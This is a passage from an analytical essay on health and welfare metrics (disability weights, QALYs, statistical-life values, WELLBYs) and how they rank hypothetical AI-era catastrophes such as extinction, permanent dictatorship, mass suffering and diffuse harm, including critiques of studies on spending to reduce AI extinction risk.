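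Ock and colleagues preferred the method that included "being dead" because it was simple and separated mild states from severe ones best. But Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) warn in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* that some people's choices between living and being dead do not fit the statistical model, so the model is likely to misplace death on the scale. For example, people who would never choose death over any illness reveal nothing about how close to death each illness is.

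The questions about health programmes have problems too. Haagsma and colleagues put them to ordinary internet users in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Raising the number of people helped by the second programme from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share of respondents who chose it by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on their education. We would expect such a small increase if many respondents were answering at random.

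The researchers therefore did not use these answers. The 2013 update of the global weights still relied on what Salomon and colleagues describe as a small number of responses from the 2010 online survey. Those respondents were volunteers, and 93% of all survey participants had higher education. The link between illness and death is the part of the scale that matters most for comparing extinction with other catastrophes, and it has the weakest evidence.

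### How the weights have changed

The first version of the study, in 1993, divided disability into six classes by how much it limited daily activities, and a panel of public health experts gave each class a weight. For the 1996 revision, a small group of health professionals used person trade-offs, which compare benefits to different numbers of people, such as extending the lives of healthy people or of people with a particular disability. According to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, the panel judged 22 conditions this way and placed the rest by analogy. Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014) report in *Review of disability weight studies* that the panel had ten experts and covered 483 health states.

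Early DALYs also included two adjustments unrelated to illness. Age weighting gave less value to a year of healthy life lost in childhood or old age. Discounting reduced the value of future years. At 3% a year, a rate that international guidelines commonly recommend, the death in the earlier example would count as about 25 DALYs instead of 45, and the ten years of depression would count as less than 6. One death would then equal just over four cases of depression instead of nearly seven. A constant harm lasting 300 years would count as about 33 years. The global study dropped both adjustments in 2010, though economists often still discount when they compare treatments.

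In the 2010 study, members of the public also replaced the experts, and the questions were only about health. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.195, and Salomon and colleagues think the new focus on health may be part of the reason.

Wording also made a large difference. The 2010 description of complete hearing loss did not mention trouble communicating with and relating to other people. When the researchers added this for the 2013 update, the weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. Duration mattered much less, as respondents gave similar answers whether both conditions in a pair lasted a week or a lifetime (a correlation of 0.98).

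Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, surveyed 3,994 Dutch adults and anchored the scale to the 2013 global weights. Intensive care had the highest weight, 0.741, while acute schizophrenia, which had the highest weight in the global study, got only 0.341. In 1997, Dutch medical experts had given terminal illness 0.93. Across the studies that the 2014 review covered, the weight for severe depression ranged from 0.147 to 0.83. At the lowest weight, a death that loses 45 years of life counts the same as ten years of severe depression for about 31 people, and at the highest, for about five.

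### QALYs

Health economists also use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts years of life instead of losses:

QALYs = years in each health state × quality weight of that state, added up over all the states

One year in full health is worth 1 QALY, and being dead is worth 0. If a patient would live 10 years at a quality of 0.5 without treatment and 12 years at 0.75 with it, the treatment gains 9 − 5 = 4 QALYs.

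In two of the methods for finding quality weights, researchers ask people directly about trade-offs with death. In a time trade-off, people choose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. Someone who thinks ten years with a condition are as good as seven healthy years gives it a weight of 0.7. In a standard gamble, people choose between living with the condition for the rest of their lives and taking a treatment that will either cure them or kill them at once. Ock and colleagues began with a 50% chance of a cure and changed it in steps of 5 percentage points until the respondent had no preference between the two options. If the respondent has no preference when the chance of a cure is 80%, the weight is 0.8.

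These methods are slow and difficult, so many studies use questionnaires instead. In one of the best known, the EQ-5D, patients report on their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Researchers then turn the answers into a quality weight with a formula based on how the public values each combination.

Unlike a disability weight, a QALY weight can be negative, so it can represent a fate worse than death. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* used EQ-5D scores that could go as low as −0.59. In *Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments*, about half the participants rated at least one health state as worse than being dead. On a scale without negative values, severe pain in the Suffering scenario could not count as worse than not being alive.

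### Why multiply length by quality?

Both measures multiply how long a condition lasts by how bad it is. For QALYs, Turner and colleagues list the conditions under which this correctly represents what a person prefers. The person must maximise expected utility, the orthodox rule for choices under uncertainty, and three more things must be true:

- How good or bad a health state is does not depend on how long it lasts.
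- People would give up the same proportion of their remaining life for a cure, however long they have left. Someone who would give up 2 of their last 10 years would also give up 8 of their last 40.
- People are neutral about risks to the length of their lives. One extra year for certain is exactly as good to them as a 50% chance of two.

Two assumptions justify multiplying the years lived with an illness by a fixed weight, q. The first is that a person considers T years with the illness as good as q × T healthy years, with the same q for every length of time. The second is that the value of healthy years is proportional to their number. If both hold, and one healthy year is worth 1, then T years with the illness are worth q × T.

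Real people don't quite meet these conditions. Turner and colleagues report that studies of gambles over survival consistently find departures from risk neutrality. The survey finding that duration hardly matters gives the first condition only a little support. The two health states in each pair always lasted equally long, so respondents never had to say whether ten years of depression are ten times as bad as one. DALYs use the same multiplication but have no comparable derivation.

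Adding up QALYs across different people would require a further value judgement even if all these conditions held for every person. Health economists express this judgement as "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY", meaning that a healthy year is worth the same whoever gains it. Under this rule, the money in Boot's example of the health budget would go to the patients with the milder disease, who would gain more from it. The rule gives no weight to the other patients' greater need. Some health economists disagree and give extra value to gains for severely ill people.

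## What disability weights miss, tested on the four scenarios

Disability weights let health researchers compare a death with ten years of severe depression, and they could also be used to compare catastrophes. Critics have objected to the weights since the 1990s. Several of their objections only modestly change a health ministry's comparison of two diseases, but can reverse the ranking of the four scenarios.

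### Is health a single quantity?

Asking which of two people is healthier assumes that blindness, depression and diarrhoea all reduce the same thing by different amounts. Critics doubt that "healthy" has a clear enough meaning for this. In everyday speech, someone with pneumonia is ill, but someone who is blind or has lost a leg may be in perfect health. Respondents who understand the word this way will give physical disabilities low weights, however much those disabilities limit people's lives.

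Infertility, for example, had a 2010 weight of only 0.011, according to *Disability Weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. At that weight, fifty years of infertility would count as about half a year of lost life. One commenter on the post, who took part in the late stages of the 2010 study, points out that people don't consider an infertile person much less healthy, but do agree that infertility makes a life quite a bit worse. The commenter thinks spending should depend on how bad a condition is for someone's life, not how unhealthy it makes them.

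*The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease* explains that the researchers narrowed the question to health in response to critics, who objected to giving poor eyesight the same weight in a society where it brings stigma as in one where it causes few problems. As a result, the weights leave out much of the harm. That may be acceptable in a study of disease, but most of the harm from a permanent dictatorship is not a loss of health.

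### How far the weights move

The weights for spinal cord injury, like the weight for complete hearing loss, jumped when researchers rewrote the descriptions for the 2013 update. Salomon and colleagues report that the weight for a treated injury at the neck rose from 0.369 to 0.589, and the weight for a treated injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296. Measured in DALYs, the injury below the neck became about six times as bad, although the injury itself had not changed.

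Defenders of the weights can answer that most barely changed. The old and new weights had a correlation of 0.992 across the conditions that appeared in both rounds. Haagsma and colleagues also compared weights from their European survey with those from 2010, and 141 of 172 fell inside the 2010 uncertainty intervals. Many of those intervals are wide, though, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds.

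The commenter on the forum post estimates that the weights introduce an error of less than a factor of two, while many of the things people compare differ by factors of 100 or more. An error that small would rarely change which health programme looks best, but it could easily change the order of extinction and suffering, because their totals differ by a factor of only 1.5.

### Whose judgement counts?

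People who live with a disability often rate it as less bad than outsiders do. *Adaptation and illness severity* cites research in which disabled people reported being nearly as happy as non-disabled people, and suggests that healthy people underestimate how well others adapt. Turner and colleagues give the example of paraplegia, which is a severe blow at first but can matter less as people gradually turn their attention to other parts of their lives.

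*The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) reports that when about 45,000 people in Sweden valued their own current health, even the worst state got a value of 0.34 on the QALY scale. Members of the UK public, who had to imagine the states they valued, put 84 of the 243 states on the same questionnaire below zero, meaning worse than being dead.

*Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviews the arguments in 82 papers about whose values to use. Patients know more about their condition, and some of their adaptation is a real improvement. For example, a cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up wheelchair sport. But patients may also be in denial, expect less from life or have forgotten what full health was like. Some critics compare them to a happy slave, who still has an interest in freedom. The same dispute arises over people who grow used to a dictatorship. The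 review tentatively favours patients' values, mainly because patients are better informed.

Using patients' values instead of the public's can shift priority from cures towards keeping people with a condition alive. Suppose the public rates quality of life with a condition at 0.5 and patients rate it at 0.8. Each year after a cure gains 0.5 QALYs by the public's values but only 0.2 by the patients'. Keeping someone with the condition alive for another year gains 0.5 QALYs by the public's values and 0.8 by the patients'.

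### Does saving a disabled person count for less?

*A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* gives an example in which a treatment raises the chance of surviving an illness from 10% to 100%. Patients who had no disability before the illness have a quality of life of 0.8 after it, so the treatment gains them 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 QALYs over the period. Patients who already had a disability have a quality of life of 0.4, so the same treatment gains them only 0.36. Measures that value everyone's survival equally assign a gain of 0.90 to both groups.

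DALYs can have the same effect. Saving a blind person who then lives for 40 years prevents the loss of 40 years of life but adds 40 × 0.195 = 7.8 years lived with disability. It therefore prevents 32.2 DALYs, compared with 40 for someone in full health. In the person trade-offs of the 1990s, experts made this judgement openly. If an expert thought it as good to extend the lives of 1,000 healthy people as those of 2,000 people with a disability, a year of life with that disability was counted as half a healthy year. Turner and colleagues say criticism of this method helped bring about the 2010 changes.

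US law restricts calculations of this kind. A section of the Affordable Care Act, quoted by the asthma and allergy charity AAFA (2023), forbids the health secretary to use a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what Medicare covers. A broader rule in the Federal Register's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) bars organisations that receive federal health funding from denying or limiting services by using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". Other ways of assessing a treatment's value remain legal.

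Texas and four other states sued to overturn the whole rule. In a settlement, the states and the federal health department ask the court to strike only the provisions on serving disabled people in integrated settings, which would leave the restriction on measures of value in force (State of Texas and HHS, *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment*, 2026).

ICER, an American institute that assesses the value of drugs, says that discarding quality-of-life measures would mean rejecting patients' own experience. Some evidence also suggests that QALYs do not usually work against disabled patients. Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, examined published studies of treatments for arthritis, diabetes and kidney disease. In 9 of 11 studies, the disabled patients gained more QALYs or the treatment was better value for them. One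 likely reason is that people in worse health often have more to gain. But this does not help a disabled patient whose treatment would lengthen life without improving its quality.

The same issue affects the total for extinction, which counts each of the 320 billion lost years as a year in full health. Turner and colleagues cite an English study that put men's life expectancy at birth at 79.67 years, or 68.21 after adjusting for health, a reduction of 14%. The same adjustment would reduce the loss from extinction to about 274 billion healthy years. It would also imply that killing everyone is less bad if some of the victims are already ill, which many people would reject.

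### Fates worse than death

QALYs, unlike DALYs, can count a state as worse than death, and researchers find the negative values by asking about trade-offs. Schneider describes a person who has no preference between two lives. One consists of five healthy years. The other consists of ten healthy years followed by ten years in some terrible state. If v is the value of a year in that state, then:

5 = 10 + 10 × v, so v = −0.5

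The person would give up five healthy years to avoid ten years in the terrible state. In principle v could be any negative number, but researchers usually set a lower limit of −1, which Schneider calls rather arbitrary. The limit prevents a few extreme answers from dominating the average.

These values vary widely. The share of states that the public puts below zero ranges from 2% in Zimbabwe to 60% in Singapore. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) note in *People in states worse than dead* that the lowest possible value is −0.594 on the older UK scale but only −0.281 on a newer one. They also surveyed 6,611 Swedes aged 65 or over, 115 of whom were in states that the older scale puts below zero. About 45% of those 115 said they were happy or fairly happy.

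Several studies also found that the average negative value hardly changes as states become more severe, which suggests that the numbers may not measure severity at all. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022) offer a more favourable explanation in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*. People differ in how severe a state has to be before they consider it worse than death. A more severe state pushes more people past that point, and the values they give, just below zero, keep the average from falling even if everyone else's values drop.

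Schneider wants health economists to stop using negative values when they assess treatments that extend life. In Schneider's example, a patient called Alice is in a health state valued at −0.1. A free treatment that gave her ten more years would count as a loss of one QALY, even if she badly wanted to live. Schneider argues that society has no right to refuse her the treatment just because other people would rather be dead than in her condition.

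This is a strong argument about treatment, but it does not show that nothing is worse than death, and Schneider does not claim that it does. In the Suffering scenario the aim would be to prevent severe pain, and nobody would have to overrule a patient who wants to live. Anyone deciding how much effort to put into preventing that pain can't assume from the start that it is less bad than death.

### Adding up the four scenarios

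In the Suffering scenario, a reasonable weight for severe pain is 0.7, which lies between the weights for severe depression and acute schizophrenia. In the Diffuse-harm scenario, a 2% loss of well-being can be treated as a weight of 0.02, although disability weights are not meant to measure well-being. Victims in the Oppression scenario have normal health, so no disability weight applies and the table uses an unknown, w.

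| Scenario | Calculation | Healthy years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, present people only | 8 billion × 40 | 320 billion |
| Extinction, with 300 years of future people | 8 billion × 300 | 2,400 billion |
| Oppression | 8 billion × 300 × w | 2,400 billion × w |
| Suffering | 1 billion × 300 × 0.7 | 210 billion |
| Diffuse harm | 6 billion × 50 × 0.02 | 6 billion |

If only present people count as victims of extinction, extinction is about one and a half times as bad as suffering, and suffering is 35 times as bad as the diffuse harm. Within this method, the diffuse harm's low rank is fairly secure, because it would not change if either weight were wrong by a factor of ten. But the diffuse harm's weight of 0.02 is not trivial, since the 2010 weight for someone who had lost a leg and received treatment was 0.021.

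We learn much less from suffering ranking below extinction, because the method guarantees that order whatever surveys find about how people feel about pain. Even at the maximum weight of 1, the Suffering scenario would total 300 billion DALYs, still below the 320 billion for extinction.

### One invented number decides the order

The total for oppression depends on w. It is higher than the total for the diffuse harm when w is above 0.0025, for suffering when w is above 210 ÷ 2,400 = 0.0875, and for the extinction of present people when w is above 320 ÷ 2,400 = 0.133. The next table shows three possible values of w, each with an illness that had a similar weight in 2010.

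| w | Illness with a similar weight | Total for oppression | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | HIV with antiretroviral treatment (0.053) | 120 billion | Extinction, suffering, oppression, diffuse harm |
| 0.10 | Mild chronic neck pain (0.101) | 240 billion | Extinction, oppression, suffering, diffuse harm |
| 0.20 | Blindness (0.195) | 480 billion | Oppression, extinction, suffering, diffuse harm |

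Oppression is the second worst of the four scenarios if life under the regime is as bad as mild chronic neck pain, and the worst if it is as bad as blindness. The method gives no way to choose between these values. If researchers surveyed people on whether a free person is healthier than an equally fit person under a dictatorship, they would find no difference, and w would be zero.

A researcher could instead ask people with 40 years left to live how many of those years they would give up to spend the rest in freedom. An answer of 3.5 years gives a w of 0.0875, which makes oppression as bad as suffering. An answer of 5.3 years gives 0.133, which makes it as bad as extinction. The two answers differ by less than two years, and few people could answer that precisely about a regime they have only imagined.

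*Disability Weights* argues that even a number one person made up on the spot can be better than refusing to use numbers, because without them people tend to neglect how many others a problem affects. This is a fair defence of rough weights. An invented w can also show what someone's ranking commits them to. For example, anyone who accepts the table's figures and thinks extinction is worse than oppression must believe that w is below 0.133. But the calculation is not evidence for that belief, since it only derives it from the ranking and figures the person already accepted.

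The threshold of 0.133 also depends on an uneven way of counting people. The totals for oppression and suffering include people who do not exist yet, while the 320 billion for extinction leaves such people out. Someone could defend this by saying that a future person can suffer under a dictatorship, but a person who never exists loses nothing. Others would treat future people the same way in every scenario:

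- If only people alive today count, extinction costs 320 billion healthy years and oppression costs 8 billion × 40 × w, or 320 billion × w.
- If 300 years of future people count, extinction costs 2,400 billion and oppression costs 2,400 billion × w.

Either way, extinction is worse than oppression for any w below 1. The ranking depends on the exact value of w only if future people count as victims of the regime but not of extinction.

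Discounting also has a large effect. At 3% a year, 300 years shrink to about 33 and 40 years to about 23. Oppression then counts as worse than the extinction of present people only when w reaches about 0.7, which is higher than the weight for severe depression.

### If severe pain is worse than death

Negative values can move suffering above extinction in the ranking. A year with a value of v is a loss of 1 − v healthy years, so the Suffering scenario loses 1 billion × 300 × (1 − v) healthy years. If severe pain is as far below death as full health is above it, v is −1 and each year of pain is a loss of two healthy years. The table gives the result for that value and for three others from the research on QALYs.

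| Value of a year in severe pain | Where the value comes from | Total for suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | Worst state in the Swedish survey of people's own health | 198 billion |
| −0.281 | Lowest value on the newer UK scale | 384 billion |
| −0.594 | Lowest value on the older UK scale | 478 billion |
| −1 | Usual limit for negative values | 600 billion |

Suffering ranks above the extinction of present people once the value of a year in severe pain falls below about −0.07, which is only slightly worse than death. All three negative values in the table are below that threshold, but the value from people who described their own health is not.

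These totals are QALYs lost compared with full health, so they are not on the same scale as the DALYs above. Turner and colleagues warn that subtracting a QALY weight from 1 does not give a proper disability weight, partly because the two now measure different things. The comparison with 320 billion is still valid if the victims of extinction would otherwise have lived in full health. It also assumes that a scale for human patients applies to the victims of the Suffering scenario, who may not be human.

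The limit of −1 matters as much here as the limit of 1 does for disability weights. If 300 years of future people count, extinction means the loss of 2,400 billion healthy years, and suffering could match that only if a year of severe pain had a value of −7. With a limit of −1, the total for suffering cannot exceed 600 billion. Researchers adopted this limit to keep a few survey answers from distorting an average, but here it would determine whether vast suffering can be worse than extinction.

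### Comparisons that the method can support

Disability weights are most useful for comparing illnesses and deaths among people who already exist. Suppose a terrorist could use AI to design either of two pathogens. One would kill 100,000 people who each had 40 years left to live, a loss of 4 million DALYs. The other would kill nobody but leave 10 million people with fatigue and insomnia for ten years. The 2010 weight for such after-effects of an infection was 0.254, so the total is 25.4 million DALYs. Even if the true weight were only a third as large, the second pathogen would do about twice as much harm as the first. No plausible error in the weight would reverse the result, so someone who objects to weighing fatigue against death at all would have to do so on moral grounds.

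Comparing extinction with severe suffering requires judging whether pain can be worse than death, a possibility that DALYs exclude by design. Comparing either with oppression requires a value for freedom, which a measure of health does not include. A funder can still use the arithmetic to find the value of w at which a decision would change, then look for evidence on whether life under the regime is that bad. That evidence would have to come from a measure broader than health, such as life satisfaction or what people would pay to avoid a harm.

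## Money and life satisfaction as common measures

Economists can ask how much people would pay to keep their freedom, or compare life satisfaction in free and unfree countries. To compare a loss of freedom with extinction, they also have to put death on the same scale, which is the hardest part of both methods.

### How economists put a figure on a life

People often pay to make their own death slightly less likely. They buy bike helmets and smoke alarms, and many will do a dangerous job only for higher wages. Economists use such choices, or surveys, to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death.

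value of a statistical life = amount a person will pay ÷ reduction in that person's risk of death

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is therefore $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million. US agencies use such figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

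This rate holds only for small risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death, because they don't have $10 million. They would probably also refuse to accept certain death for $10 million, since they couldn't spend it. The rate is doubtful even for a 1% risk, because it values avoiding that risk at $100,000, more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year.

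Applying the rate of $10 million per life to all 330 million Americans gives $3,300 trillion, which is nearly 120 years of the country's output and more than anyone could pay. The total also includes nothing for the survival of people's children, their country or humanity, because people who buy a bike helmet expect the rest of the world to go on if they die. Economists can still use the rate for small changes in the chance of extinction, because these change each person's own risk of death only slightly.

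### Why the figure rises with income

Rich people will pay more than poor people for the same cut in risk, mainly because an extra dollar matters less to them. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) converts the value of the rest of a person's life into dollars by dividing it by the value to them of one more dollar. In his model, a person who consumes twice as much as another gets a quarter of the benefit from an extra dollar. If the rest of their lives would be equally good, the richer person's is worth four times as many dollars.

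Researchers have few direct estimates of the value of a statistical life in poor countries, so they usually extrapolate from rich ones. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a common approach in which this value rises by about 1.5% for every 1% rise in income. By that rule, if the value is $10 million for an American, it is $10,000 for someone with a hundredth of the American's income. A funder who only added up dollars would save one American rather than 999 people at that income.

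One correction is to give more weight to money that goes to poorer people. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to assessing spending, weights each group by (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3, so a pound for people on half the median income counts as about £2.46. The Treasury designed the formula for groups within Britain, but in the example above it would turn $10,000 into about $4 million and close much of the gap. A simpler correction is to use one figure for everybody.

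### How much to spend on AI's extinction risk

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) while limiting a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. If AI is at least as dangerous, similar spending might be justified. The model's main assumptions are:

- There is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and the danger comes once, in ten years' time.
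- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and further spending would achieve less and less.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

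The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the assumptions. Spending at that rate for ten years would total 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person, and would lower each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The mismatch seems to come from the units in the March 2025 version of the model, which compares a benefit measured in single years of income with a cost that people pay every year for ten years. With the units aligned, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best level of spending would be zero. The simulations use the same model, so their results are probably also too high.

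Jones's figure for how well the spending works is a guess, so this doesn't show that large spending would be a waste. A simpler test is to ask how much the spending would have to reduce risk. Spending 1% of GDP for one year costs about $850 per person. At $10 million per life, that is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 1 in 12,000.

### Preventing catastrophes with ordinary cost-benefit analysis

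Shulman and Thornley ask what the US government should pay to prevent nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates, they put an average American's risk of dying in one of these within ten years at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They propose a set of measures, including vaccine development, arms control and AI safety research, that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume that these would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value the benefit in four steps:

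1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe that kills 5 billion gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Each American's risk therefore falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

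The benefits exceed the costs even with a low value per life and a high discount rate. With figures that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. The least certain number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which they defend as a low bar but don't derive. On their cautious figures, the measures would still pay for themselves if they cut the risk by only 0.062 points. However, the result is little help in deciding how much to spend on AI in particular, since AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics.

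Shulman and Thornley give no weight to the loss of future generations, because they think voters would reject the sacrifices that a very high weight would require. They also leave out benefits to people in other countries.

Both studies count only deaths, so neither gives any value to preventing a dictatorship that keeps everyone alive. Economists could extend the method by asking people what they would pay to make such a dictatorship less likely. Someone who would pay $1,000 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and $200 for the same cut in their risk of living under a permanent dictatorship, treats the dictatorship as a fifth as bad as their own death. But HM Treasury warns that answers to such questions are often biased or inconsistent. The survey would also miss most victims in the Oppression and Suffering scenarios, because digital minds and people not yet born have no money to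 offer.

### Measuring life satisfaction

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. British statisticians ask people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", where 0 means "not at all" and 10 means "completely". Researchers then estimate how much unemployment, illness or a new policy changes the answers, so respondents don't have to guess how they would feel about a harm they have never experienced.

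HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. A programme that raises someone's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years produces 0.4 WELLBYs, worth £2,600 in each of the two years. The Treasury set the low end of the range to match the value it already gave a QALY, and took the high end from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction (HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*). The figure was still current in June 2026, when an MP asked about updating the guidance and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the 2021 document (Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

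Life satisfaction and willingness to pay can give different values for the same harm. The Treasury's guidance includes a study of a water company's customers that valued sewage flooding both ways. For sewage inside a home, the harm to well-being was £145,220 based on the fall in life satisfaction after real floods, but £101,500 based on what customers said they would pay to avoid the risk. For sewage outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200 respectively.

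The WELLBY has two advantages over money for comparing catastrophes. A point of life satisfaction counts the same for rich and poor, and the measure can reflect the effects of losing political freedom. The Treasury lists trust in institutions and the ability to influence decisions among the things linked to well-being. But people under a dictatorship could still report that they are satisfied out of fear or habit.

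### At what score is life no better than not existing?

WELLBYs can measure an improvement in someone's life without reference to death. To measure the value of saving a life, researchers also need a neutral point, the score at which living is no better than not existing. The survey doesn't provide one, because people who say they are "not at all" satisfied have not said whether they would rather be dead.

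Suppose a person with 40 years left to live has a life satisfaction of 7. If the neutral point is 0, saving that person produces 7 × 40 = 280 WELLBYs. If the neutral point is 5, only the two points above it count, and the total is 2 × 40 = 80. Raising someone else's satisfaction by one point for ten years produces 10 WELLBYs in either case. Saving the life is therefore as good as 28 such improvements if the neutral point is 0, but only eight if it is 5.

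The neutral point can also change the order of the four scenarios. The table assumes that people normally score 7, that severe pain lowers the score to 0, and that only people alive today count as victims of extinction.

| Neutral point | WELLBYs from saving one life | WELLBYs lost in the Extinction scenario | WELLBYs lost in the Suffering scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 2,240 billion | 2,100 billion |
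| 2 | 200 | 1,600 billion | 2,100 billion |
| 5 | 80 | 640 billion | 2,100 billion |

Extinction is slightly worse than suffering if the neutral point is 0, but less than a third as bad if the neutral point is 5. The Oppression scenario covers 2,400 billion years of life. It is as bad as extinction if the regime lowers life satisfaction by 0.93 points with a neutral point of 0, or by 0.27 points with a neutral point of 5.

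Both extremes have uncomfortable implications. A neutral point of 0 on the life satisfaction scale rules out any fate worse than death, as disability weights also do. If the neutral point is 5, saving the life of someone who scores 4 counts as harming them.

### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) uses WELLBYs to compare preventing a young child's death with doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, instead compares these outcomes by giving each a "moral weight". For years its own staff provided the weights. In 2019 it paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask people much like those its charities help how they value such outcomes.

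IDinsight surveyed 1,820 people in poor households in Ghana and Kenya. Interviewers described an imaginary disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, and asked what respondents would pay, in instalments, for a medicine that cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. Redfern and colleagues report an average of $393, adjusted for local prices. Dividing this by the 0.005 reduction in risk gives a value of a statistical life of about $78,600. That is over 100 times respondents' annual consumption and more than double the usual estimate extrapolated from rich countries.

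In a second exercise, respondents chose between programmes for their community. For example, one would save six children and give $1,000 to each of five families, while the other would save five children and give $1,000 to each of ten families. Interviewers raised the number of families in the second programme until the respondent switched to it or the cash reached $10 million.

GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) converts the answers into the number of people whose consumption would have to double for a year to be as good as preventing one death:

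| Source of the weight | Death of a child under 5 | Death of an older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice of programmes | 318 | 167 |

GiveWell settled on 100 for both groups, then adjusted the weights by age after surveying about 70 of its largest donors. The current weights are 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old and 2.3 for a year of healthy life lost to disability (GiveWell, 2025).

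Some of GiveWell's choices don't depend on the exact rate. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* roughly estimates that $10,000 could either double the consumption of 15 very poor people for a year or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Counting only these direct effects, preventing the deaths is better if preventing one is worth more than 7.5 doublings, and every figure in the table is far higher than that.

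The survey is much weaker evidence for any precise rate. Only about 34% of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk of death. In an earlier pilot, making the imaginary vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay, so using the larger effect would have cut the estimated value of a life to a fifteenth. The choices between programmes implied that saving people over 40 had negative value, which almost certainly reflects a fault in the method.

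About 38% of respondents always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash for poor families, and some of them said that life is sacred and can't be compared with money. These choices set no upper limit on the value of a life and made the average very imprecise. In Kenya, saving one child was worth about 15 cash transfers of $1,000, and in Ghana about 201.

*Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes IDinsight's attempt to improve the method in 2025 with pilots in Kenya and India. Interviewers gave people more time to think and checked their understanding more carefully, but the answers were no more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still refused any amount of cash in place of a child's life. Nearly everyone refused the cash when the alternative was access to family planning for a young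 woman.

Many respondents who refused to trade contraception for any amount of money for poor families were probably objecting to the trade-off itself, since it is hard to believe that nearly everyone values contraception so highly. Their refusals are therefore poor evidence that they rank one good infinitely above the other. People would probably object in the same way to a survey that asked how many years of dictatorship are as bad as extinction.

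## Small harms to very many people

Many people in the IDinsight survey would not trade a child's life for any amount of cash. Their answers fit a common view that small benefits to many people can't add up to a life. If that view is right, a small loss of privacy could never be as bad as a catastrophe that kills people, even if AI products inflicted it on billions.

Simple arithmetic gives the opposite answer. The Diffuse-harm scenario takes away 6 billion years of healthy life, the same as 150 million deaths that each take away 40 years. By this reckoning, it would be right to let a million people die to prevent it.

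### Small, imperceptible and accumulating harms

A harm is diffuse if very many people share it and each loses only a little. Job insecurity is an example. Someone who keeps their job but worries for years that AI will replace them is slightly worse off, and hundreds of millions of people could be in the same position.

Other harms are too small to notice one at a time. Derek Parfit's 1984 example is the harmless torturers. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that turns up the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount nobody can feel, and every victim ends up in agony. Parfit concluded that each torturer still acts wrongly, because together they cause terrible pain. Similarly, one fake video may reduce people's trust in real ones by too little for anyone to notice, but a million could leave people unable to tell what is true. It may be hard to say who is to blame, but a funder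 can ignore that question and look at the total loss to each victim, which may not be small.

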